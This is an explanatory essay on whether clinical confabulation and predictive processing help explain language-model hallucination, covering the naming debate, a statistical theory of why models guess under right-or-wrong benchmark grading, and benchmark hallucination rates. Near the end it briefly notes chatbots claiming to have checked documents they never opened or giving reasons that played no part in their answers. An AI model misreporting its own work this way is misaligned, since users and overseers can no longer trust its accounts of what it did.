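# Whether predictive processing and clinical confabulation illuminate model hallucination

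## The terms compared and how to judge the comparison

Model hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A language model is a computer program, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to a user. Its errors can be fluent and detailed, and many writers explain them by comparing models with human minds. Some draw on predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its input and correcting the prediction when it is wrong. Others draw on clinical confabulation, in which a patient, usually after brain damage, gives a false account without intending to deceive.

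In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held a defence lawyer in contempt and fined him $5,000 over a brief he had filed in a murder appeal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, assuming it would produce a reliable summary. The brief contained testimony from witnesses the model had invented. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) lists four names from the court's order, including an Officer Michelle Amarillo.

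In *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti describes Henry, a patient whose memory is impaired after damage to the front of his brain. Henry says, correctly, that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but it has been thirty years. Asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, though they are his biological children.

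On the surface, the officer and the adoption have much in common. Both are specific and plausible, fit what the questioner wanted, and come without any hint of doubt. A listener who did not know the facts would have no reason to object. Clinicians have been in this position. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day to accompany a friend. The radiologist suspected nothing, but there was no friend, and MG himself was waiting for a scan.

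Henry has no reliable memory of his marriage to consult, whereas ChatGPT had case materials to work from. A gap in knowledge can therefore explain Henry's answer much better than it explains the officer.

### How a language model is trained and answers

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next.

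Developers set the parameters in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. The penalty depends on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether the text is true. A model picks up both facts and common errors because both help it predict what people have written.

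After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, then reward the answers that human or model judges prefer. They can also teach it abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

To answer, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software selects a token, and the model takes the lengthened text as its new input. This repeats until the answer is complete. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z*ᵢ, the software selects it with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature moves the output away from the most likely tokens, which adds variety but also increases the risk of error.

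Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, an early invention influences everything after it. Once the model has written "Officer Michelle", it is far more likely to continue with a surname than a retraction. An answer can draw on the model's parameters, which ordinarily stay fixed while it answers, and on the context, meaning the conversation and any documents in it. Many current systems also search for documents, write out intermediate reasoning or check a draft before the user sees it.

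### Hallucination, confabulation, delusion and lying

Clinicians distinguish perceptual hallucination, confabulation, delusion, and lying, which people confuse in everyday speech. A perceptual hallucination is an experience of perceiving something that is not there. Under the standard clinical definition, which *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* repeats, confabulations are statements or actions that unintentionally conflict with the patient's history, background, and present or future situation. A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Lying requires the speaker to present a statement as true while believing it is untrue.

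A single patient can show how these differ. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist in hospital after an artery at the base of her brain ruptured. She believed she was working at the clinic, and she repeatedly left therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. She was confabulating. Her belief came from real work habits that no longer applied.

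Suppose instead that she had heard a patient calling from an empty corridor. That would have been a perceptual hallucination, even if she knew the corridor was empty. If she had remembered her retirement clearly but believed, against all evidence, that the staff were hiding patients from her, a psychiatrist would call it a delusion. If she had known that nobody was waiting and only wanted to get out of therapy, she would have been lying. She might have said "A patient is waiting for me" in all four cases, so the sentence alone isn't enough to tell them apart. We would also need to know what she perceived, remembered, believed and intended, and these are the things in dispute with a language model.

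The boundaries are less clear than the example suggests. Schnider's patient also held on to her idea although everything around her in the hospital should have corrected it, which brings her close to delusion. Researchers also disagree on whether a confabulation has to be false. Bortolotti prefers definitions that require only that the claim be ill-grounded, that is, not based on the relevant evidence, since a patient without access to the evidence may be right by accident. If Henry had guessed thirty years, he would have been right but no better informed. The same problem arises with models. If a model correctly guesses a stranger's birthday, the answer is not a hallucination as defined above, though the model produced it in the same way it would have produced a wrong one.

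### The dispute over names

"Hallucination" is the established word among engineers. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) applies it to text that appears reasonable, fluent and coherent but lacks grounding in accurate information. Critics object that nothing in this definition concerns perception.

Smith, Greaves and Panch argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) that the word "hallucination" implies that models perceive, and are therefore conscious of something. They write that models have no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake such experiences for reality. The neuroscientist Anil Seth likewise argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that human hallucinations are mainly conscious experiences that no longer correspond to reality, and that people who say an AI system hallucinates implicitly credit it with a capacity for experience.

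Smith and colleagues recommend "confabulation". They concede that the word is less vivid and that fewer people understand it, but they hold that it describes how models generate content from patterns and context, and that it does not imply consciousness. The second claim is too generous, because the word carries its own assumptions about belief and sincerity. Someone who confabulates typically believes the story, and the phrase "without intent to deceive" distinguishes that person from a speaker who does intend to deceive. Whether a model believes anything is as hard a question as whether it experiences anything.

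Others use the same word for different reasons. In a March 2023 blog post, Beren Millidge called the behaviour of models "identical" to that of confabulating patients. An amnesic asked about a forgotten event invents a plausible story. Split-brain patients, whose main connection between the cerebral hemispheres has been cut, invent reasons for movements that the other hemisphere initiated. Millidge suggests that models behave this way because factual questions in their training text are followed by the answers, so a model that lacks an answer has learned to supply something plausible instead. This explanation proposes a mechanism, but as a claim that models cannot admit ignorance, it fits a model straight from pretraining better than one that developers have since trained to abstain.

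The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2025), in *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"*, prefers the word "confabulation" but rejects the comparison with memory loss. He points instead to Capgras syndrome, in which patients insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and to Cotard syndrome, in which they may insist that they are dead. Unlike chatbots, he notes, patients feel, and some grow violent when confronted with the evidence, while a chatbot apologises at once because its makers have trained it to. He adds that nobody knows the mechanism behind confabulation in patients. If he is right, the word cannot explain model errors, because confabulation in patients is itself unexplained. Schnider does propose a mechanism for the form he studies, so Harnad's claim may be too sweeping, but it is still a fair warning against treating "confabulation" as a causal explanation.

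In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts the comparison itself. He observes that people say untrue things because they lie, misremember, fail to think or suffer from a disorder, and he holds that model errors come from "a different underlying process". On his account, models reconstruct which words are likely in a context. That process produces both true and false statements, and it would produce some false ones even if the training data were perfect.

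His point about a single process has force. Schnider's patients differ from other people with amnesia in where their brains are damaged, while a model that invents a witness has suffered no damage. But human memory is also partly reconstruction, so producing true and false statements by the same process does not distinguish models from people. Marcus also says that models do not know truth from falsehood and cannot check their own work. The claim about checking fits a model on its own better than a system that looks up documents before it replies. Experiments on a model's internal activity can test the claim about truth.

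The fullest attempt to keep both "hallucination" and "confabulation" comes from psychiatry. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) divide the terms by type of system. They call errors in text models confabulations and reserve "hallucinations" for errors in speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turn recorded sound into text and sometimes write down words that nobody spoke. A speech recogniser's output can contradict its input, as a perceptual hallucination contradicts what is there to be heard. They reply to the objection about experience that the parallel is "functional rather than experiential". Two systems can go wrong under similar conditions, whatever they are made of and whether or not they feel anything. People who hear voices are more likely than others to pick words out of ambiguous sounds, and Whisper is more likely to insert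 words where there is silence, noise or poor articulation.

The reply is good up to a point, since an engineer can use "hallucination" in this sense without implying that Whisper has an inner life. But the reason given for dividing the two kinds of system does not quite justify the division. De Boer and colleagues would say that the text model behind the New Mexico brief confabulated, yet that model also had an input it could contradict. The cases differ in whether an answer departs from evidence in the system's input or from facts the system never had, and a text model can do either.

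Their larger thesis is that brains and models can both be described as inference systems working under uncertainty. They argue that hallucinations and confabulations, biological or artificial, arise when the balance between prior expectation and incoming evidence is systematically distorted. They acknowledge that Whisper does not carry out Bayesian inference, which uses probability theory to combine expectation with evidence, and that text models have no memory of life events and no executive control. They also write that the likeness in confabulation lies mainly in observable behaviour. With these limits, the thesis is a very broad description that would also fit a mistaken weather forecast.

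Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, would drop the popular terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting", arguing that none of them gives a better understanding of chatbots' factual errors. Technical papers also define "confabulation" differently. *ReFACT* (2025) uses it for fluent, plausible content with subtle inaccuracies, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that persist whatever one changes when running the model.

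### Shared, unshared and untested features

Any two things are alike in some respects, so an argument about names can go on indefinitely. In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed a more useful approach, using terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* explains them with a scale model of an aeroplane. The ratio of wing to tail is the same in the model and the aircraft, which is a positive analogy. The model is made of wood and the aircraft is not, which is a negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features that nobody yet knows to be shared or unshared. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, for example, matched hydrogen well at first, but when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the untested features turned out to be unshared.

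An analogy needs more than a large number of likenesses to support an inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an absurd example in which "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as", said of lines, yet nobody would conclude that lines of equal length gather in flocks. Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected, in the better-known system, to the feature one wants to infer in the other. She also required that the other system have all the essential features of the better-known one. Physicists had developed the theory of heat by analogy with a flowing fluid, but by her standard the analogy was no longer acceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

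Whisper shows why the causal requirement matters. De Boer and colleagues note that 38% of its hallucinations contain explicit harm, such as violence or sexual innuendo, and that the voices patients hear are also often abusive or threatening. By their own account, this striking resemblance has no common cause. Whisper's violent phrases reflect regularities in its training data. The voices are part of a person's conscious experience, and de Boer and colleagues link them to the misattribution of inner speech. The resemblance alone therefore gives an engineer no reason to expect that a treatment for one would help with the other.

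Hesse's causal requirement may be too strict as a general rule. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metals. He knew that pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, but not whether it would attract lightning. He had no causal theory connecting the twelve properties to this one, but he had a definite question and proposed an experiment to answer it.

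We can already say whether patients and models share some features. Both produce plausible content, and both are sensitive to leading questions. Eyewitnesses "remember" broken glass after hearing that two cars smashed into each other, and a model asked to explain why vaccines cause autism is more likely to accept the false premise. Only patients have a personal past that they remember. Other features, such as a failure of checking, can be compared only by experiment. De Boer and colleagues describe an "editor" in the human mind that tests each memory against earlier memories and the task at hand, and patients confabulate when it fails. Whether a given model has a part that does this, and whether its errors occur when that part fails, is the kind of question Franklin asked.

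### Three grades of usefulness

At a minimum, a comparison can provide a better name. The word "confabulation" may stop readers from imagining that ChatGPT sees things, which has some value, but it doesn't help anyone build a more accurate model.

An explanation after the fact goes further by showing how the human mechanism would lead one to expect an error that is already known. Most of the remedies that de Boer and colleagues match with psychiatry belong here. They compare reality testing, in which patients learn to ask whether an experience makes sense and whether others share it, with consistency checks, document searches and models that criticise one another. Engineers already had these three techniques, and the comparison reorganises them.

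The highest grade goes to a prediction made before the result is known. Philosophers contrast this with accommodation, which means fitting a theory to facts already known. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is true in general. Prediction is especially important for comparisons with model hallucination because neurology describes many disorders, and a writer who has already seen the error can choose whichever fits. Millidge chose amnesia and the split brain, Harnad Capgras syndrome, and Smith and colleagues damage to the right hemisphere. Each choice looks apt, although these conditions differ greatly.

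If a model sometimes errs because a check fails while its knowledge is intact, as the idea of a failed editor suggests, then its internal activity should sometimes contain the right answer when it produces a wrong one. Researchers can look for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity to detect what information it contains. A negative result would count against the idea, but a positive result would support the comparison with patients only if we would not expect the same result from the statistics of training alone.

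## A statistical explanation of model hallucination that needs no brain

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute model hallucination to how developers train and test models. They argue that pretraining would lead a model to produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true, and that these errors persist after post-training because most tests reward guessing. Three of the four worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. Their argument does not depend on perception, memory or brain damage, so a comparison with human minds is useful only where it explains or predicts something this account does not.

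"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each invented a different title for his doctoral dissertation.

### Generating true statements is harder than recognising them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They divide all the plausible statements of some kind, such as sentences that give a person a birthday, into a set *V* of |*V*| valid statements and a set *E* of |*E*| errors. They assume that the training text contains only valid statements. The judging task is a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and the other half are errors picked at random from *E*, each equally likely.

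A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and invalid otherwise. The misclassification rate is the proportion of items that this rule gets wrong. The model's error rate is the proportion of false statements in what it generates. Kalai and colleagues prove that

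error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, *δ*, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes the rule can make. If the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, the rule wrongly accepts it. The false statements share half of the test equally, so this one adds 1/(2|*E*|) to the misclassification rate. It adds more than 1/|*E*|, over twice as much, to the model's error rate.

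The rule can also wrongly reject true statements that the model gives a low probability. If these make up 30% of the training text, they add 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. When *δ* is zero, 30% of the model's own output must also lie below the threshold. Nearly all of that 30% must be false, because it can include at most |*V*| true statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

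If the model has never seen a particular birthday, it can do no better than give each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability falls just below it. The rule therefore rejects every date, correctly for the wrong ones and mistakenly for the right one. Since the right date accounts for half of the test, the misclassification rate is 1/2. Here *δ* is zero, so the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

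A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives a date and the model never does, *δ* is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A model can therefore avoid errors by departing from the statistics of its training text, but pretraining discourages this. If a model puts too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the training penalty, so training should shrink *δ*.

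This property is a form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, measured a related kind of calibration. The pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after post-training.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

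Birthdays are arbitrary, meaning that a model cannot infer one it has not seen from patterns in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a bound for such facts from a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species she has seen only once, she can expect about 20% of her next sightings to be of species new to her.

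The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern birthdays that the text does not contain. For those, the rule does no better than a coin toss. Its overall misclassification rate is therefore at least about 10%, and doubling that gives 20%. So a base model (one straight from pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

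"About" covers several corrections. Let *s* be the proportion of training statements whose fact appears only once, and *N* the number of training statements. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The 2 is the number of valid replies to each question, which are the right date and "I don't know". With *s* at 0.2, a hundred million training statements and perfect calibration, the corrections lower the bound from 20% to about 18%. With only ten thousand statements, the term in *N* is about 0.9, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

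Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be much higher. A model could memorise every date it has seen and, for the rest, guess a random date as often as the training text would give one. It would be calibrated and would err about 20% of the time. These are percentages of questions, not people. Famous birthdays such as Einstein's come up often, and large models seldom get them wrong.

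### Why the errors survive post-training

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Post-training can move a model in that direction, but it makes the model less well calibrated. They think post-training has not gone further because of how models are graded.

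"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares models with students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones when they are unsure. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a mistake or a blank earns nothing. A student who is 10% confident in an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from leaving the question blank, so guessing is better.

Now suppose a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A student with confidence *p* expects *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The 10% guess then has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points.

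| Threshold *t* | Cost of a mistake | Expected score at 10% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth can give partial credit, but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A model that guessed whenever it was unsure would therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answered "I don't know".

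A benchmark can affect a model directly if developers also train on it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of math problems. When developers use it to reward a model during post-training, any response without the correct number earns zero, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. The argument that this scoring rewards guessing is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess has a fair chance of being right. With open answers, guessing helps only if the model has some relevant information.

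Unlike the comparisons with patients, the comparison with students rests on a shared cause. The scoring rule makes guessing the best policy for anyone or anything that maximises the score, regardless of its internal workings. The likeness does not extend beyond exams. Kalai and colleagues observe that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty from everyday life, where inventing a birthday soon leads to embarrassment, while developers judge models mainly by exams.

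They propose stating the penalty in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks, as some human exams do. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar diagnosis, though it exempted tasks such as coding, where a failed attempt can still be useful. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on factual questions now counts for 10% of the score in its main index of model ability, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%.

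### How widely current models differ

Those two components come from a test introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test originally had 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models must answer without looking anything up. One question, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks for the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

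Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The last figure means that of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59%. The rest were partly correct answers and abstentions. This does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. A very knowledgeable model can have a high rate and still make few errors, because there are few questions it fails to answer correctly.

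Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, for example, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered 12% of all questions wrongly, or about 57% of the 21% it did not get right. The same calculation gives approximate figures for the other models whose net scores Artificial Analysis reported.

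| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. The third column shows how many false statements to expect, while the last column is the better guide to how a model behaves when it lacks the answer.

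The choice of grading strongly affects how models compare, as results from September on an older set of questions show. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis reported that Argon got 50% right with a hallucination rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, got 63% right with a rate of 51%. Right-or-wrong grading puts Astra well ahead. Artificial Analysis' own score subtracts one point for each mistake, which nearly ties the two models, at 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra. If it subtracted three, Argon would score about 27 and Astra about 6. A developer who cares about right-or-wrong grading therefore has little reason to build a model like Argon.

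The rates also depend heavily on the questions. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% when the company moved to a new version of the test without the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis measured a 50% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's launch announcement first listed 4.2% and later 2%, according to Fortune (2026).

### Is hallucination fixed by architecture?

Some errors depend on a model's architecture, the design of the mathematical function that developers train. A trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two, cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the word that determines the pronoun is too far back. If the two continuations are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

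Modern models have a milder problem with spelling because they receive text as tokens, not letters. When asked how many times D occurs in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem applies to any architecture, and to models that do not predict one word at a time. It supports Marcus's claim that models would produce some falsehoods even if their training data were perfect, but only for calibrated base models. It sets no minimum rate of falsehoods for the finished assistants that people use.

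The spread from 4% to 59% is hard to reconcile with the idea that architecture fixes how often a model hallucinates. Developers don't publish enough about these systems to rule out that design differences play a role, but closer comparisons also count against the idea. The same model, Carbon, has a rate of 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

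*KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two small models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each gave a description that matched the reference for 38.8% of the people and things in the test. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained much more often. When two models give the same number of correct answers, the one that abstains more must make fewer errors, so the negative correlation between abstention and hallucination is expected. The useful finding is that two models with equal knowledge, by this measure, can respond so differently to questions they can't answer.

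However, abstention can leave many questions unanswered. In the same test, three other models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined to answer about half of the questions. On an earlier AA-Omniscience leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model can get a low rate by abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong or by hardly answering at all. By the company's net score, a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

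### Objections and what the account leaves unexplained

The argument about grading is less secure than the theorem. It shows what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, and the survey of benchmarks shows that most of them reward this. Neither shows that post-training has made models guess for that reason. The differences between current models fit the argument, but undisclosed differences in training could also explain them. A direct test would train copies of one base model under different penalties and compare how often they guess. The account at least makes a definite prediction about the result, which few comparisons between models and patients do.

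Invented references are a problem for the theory of pretraining. Kalai and Vempala point out that a published article's title usually appears many times, in indexes, on web pages and in other articles. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent such titles, although models are notorious for doing so. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else it must learn. This explanation is plausible, but the bound for facts that appear once does not predict it.

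The New Mexico brief is also hard to explain statistically. Kalai and Vempala see no clear reason of this kind for errors that contradict a document the model has been given, since a system could check each claim against the document and remove those that fail. A more general theorem by Kalai and colleagues does cover such errors, but only by treating them like any other misclassification. It doesn't estimate how often a model given a transcript can be expected to invent a witness.

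The theorem's rule also uses only the probability that a model gives to a statement. The model's internal activity, or how much its repeated answers agree in meaning, may be a better guide to whether the statement is true, so the theorem does not rule out the idea of a failed check.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify what counts as an error. They count a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely invented, and their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leave out answers that express partial doubt.

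For the same reason, the account does not predict which falsehood a model will produce. In the birthday example, all 364 wrong dates are equally likely, but real inventions tend to fit their context. ChatGPT added a police officer to a murder appeal, and Henry's explanation of his children fitted the marriage he had just described. Police officers often testify in murder cases, so statistics could explain the officer too, but that explanation would have to come from patterns in the text, not from the theorem.

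The account also does not cover what models report about themselves. A chatbot may state that it has checked a document it never opened, or explain an answer with reasons that played no part in producing it. Such a statement can count as an error under the theorem, but the theorem does not explain why the model describes a check or a reason at all, or whether the description has any connection with what happened inside the model.

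## Perception as prediction, and how it explains hallucinations in people

The statistical account does not explain which falsehood a model will produce. For people, predictive processing does explain what they hallucinate. According to this theory, a person having a perceptual hallucination perceives something the brain expected, because the brain gave that expectation more weight than the evidence from the senses.

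*Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (Buck, Iigaya and Horga, 2025) gives the example of a passenger in a noisy subway station who hears a sound that might be her name. If she has arranged to meet someone there, she is more likely to conclude that that person called her, even if nobody did.

### Predictions, prediction errors and precision

The theory describes the brain as a hierarchy. Mancini and Nour (2025), in *If Mismatch Negativity Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, compare its levels to the letters, words and sentences of a text. Higher levels deal with more abstract things that last longer.

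Predictions pass down the hierarchy. A reader who has read "the cat sat on the" expects the word "mat", and therefore the letters M, A and T. Each level compares the prediction it receives with what arrives from below and passes the difference, the prediction error, up. If the printed word is "map", the first two letters match and only the third produces an error. The error passes up until some level changes its estimate, which leads to new predictions, and the cycle continues until little error remains.

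A hurried reader may still see "mat". The theory explains this through precision, the reliability that the brain assigns to a prior or to evidence. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a source that varies little has high precision. An error that comes from clear print should change the guess more than one that comes from a smudge. If the prior and the evidence both have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the best estimate is an average weighted by precision:

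estimate = (*π*ₚ × prior + *π*ₑ × evidence) / (*π*ₚ + *π*ₑ)

Here *π*ₚ is the precision of the prior and *π*ₑ that of the evidence. Suppose a listener is waiting for a faint tone. We represent the tone as 1 and silence as 0. She expects the tone, so her prior is 1, with a precision of 4. The signal from her ears indicates silence, so the evidence is 0, with a precision of 1. Her estimate is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0)/5 = 0.8, which is close to hearing a tone. If we swap the two precisions, the estimate falls to 0.2.

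The same formula can be written as a correction:

estimate = prior + *π*ₑ/(*π*ₚ + *π*ₑ) × (evidence − prior)

The last bracket is the prediction error, which is −1 in both cases. The first listener corrects her expectation by a fifth of the error, and the second by four fifths.

| Listener | Precision of prior | Precision of evidence | Estimate | Precision of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong expectation | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
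| Clear evidence | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Poor hearing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

The listener with poor hearing has an ordinary expectation but very unreliable evidence, and her estimate is also 0.8. The precisions of the expectation and the evidence affect the estimate only through their ratio. The precision of the estimate is the sum of the two, so she should be less certain than the listener with a strong expectation.

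### What controls a "controlled hallucination"

The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, describes sensory information as feedback on expectations, which supply most of what we perceive. Anil Seth has also popularised the phrase "controlled hallucination" for ordinary perception. On this view, the brain generates the content of perception itself, and prediction errors from the senses keep it in line with the world, so the phrase does not imply that everything we see is false.

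Collerton, Tsuda and Nara (2024), in *Episodic Visual Hallucinations, Inference and Free Energy*, explain that a system that perceives by prediction can always produce something that is not there, and that rapid correction keeps it accurate. This correction is the control in "controlled hallucination". They add that a person who sees a stranger in an empty room also fails to see the lamp behind him. A perceptual hallucination therefore requires both a wrong expectation, such as the stranger, and a failure to correct it with the evidence, such as the lamp. Clark suggests calling hallucination "uncontrolled perception", which describes this failure better.

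### Hearing tones that nobody played

Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, taught people to expect a tone and measured how much weight they gave that expectation. They first measured how loud the tone had to be for each person to detect it in white noise. They then showed a checkerboard while playing the tone in the noise, and participants reported whether they heard it. Early in the experiment, they often played the tone at the level each person could detect, so people learned to expect it with the checkerboard. Later, they increasingly showed the checkerboard with a fainter tone or none. Across 360 trials, they counted every "yes" to an absent tone as a conditioned hallucination.

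The 59 participants belonged to four groups. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, and 14 had a similar illness but did not hear them. Another 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and the last 15 neither heard voices nor had a diagnosis. Comparing the groups helps separate differences linked to hearing voices from those linked to illness.

People in all four groups reported tones that nobody had played. Those who heard voices, whether or not they were ill, reported such tones more often and with more confidence. They differed from the others only when the tone was absent or so faint that participants had a 25% chance of detecting it, so they were not simply saying "yes" more often to everything.

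Powers and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model to each person's answers. One of its parameters, *ν*, is the weight of the prior relative to the evidence, so a value above 1 means the prior counts for more. Voice-hearers had a higher *ν*, again regardless of diagnosis. Psychosis was instead associated with being slower to register that the link between checkerboard and tone had become less stable.

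A "yes" does not prove that a person heard anything. A listener with an estimate of only 0.2 would also report a tone if she said "yes" to anything above 0.1. Powers and colleagues offer two findings as evidence that people did hear the absent tones. Brain areas that respond to real tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence. The groups also differed in the part of the mathematical model that represents perception, but not in the part that turns a perception into an answer.

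The brain activity is the better evidence, though vividly imagining a tone might produce similar activity. The second reply depends on the model separating perception from decision in the right place. Buck and colleagues point out that in such a model, adding an expectation is equivalent to lowering the standard of evidence for saying "yes". Researchers cannot tell the two apart from answers alone, so they also need measures such as confidence.

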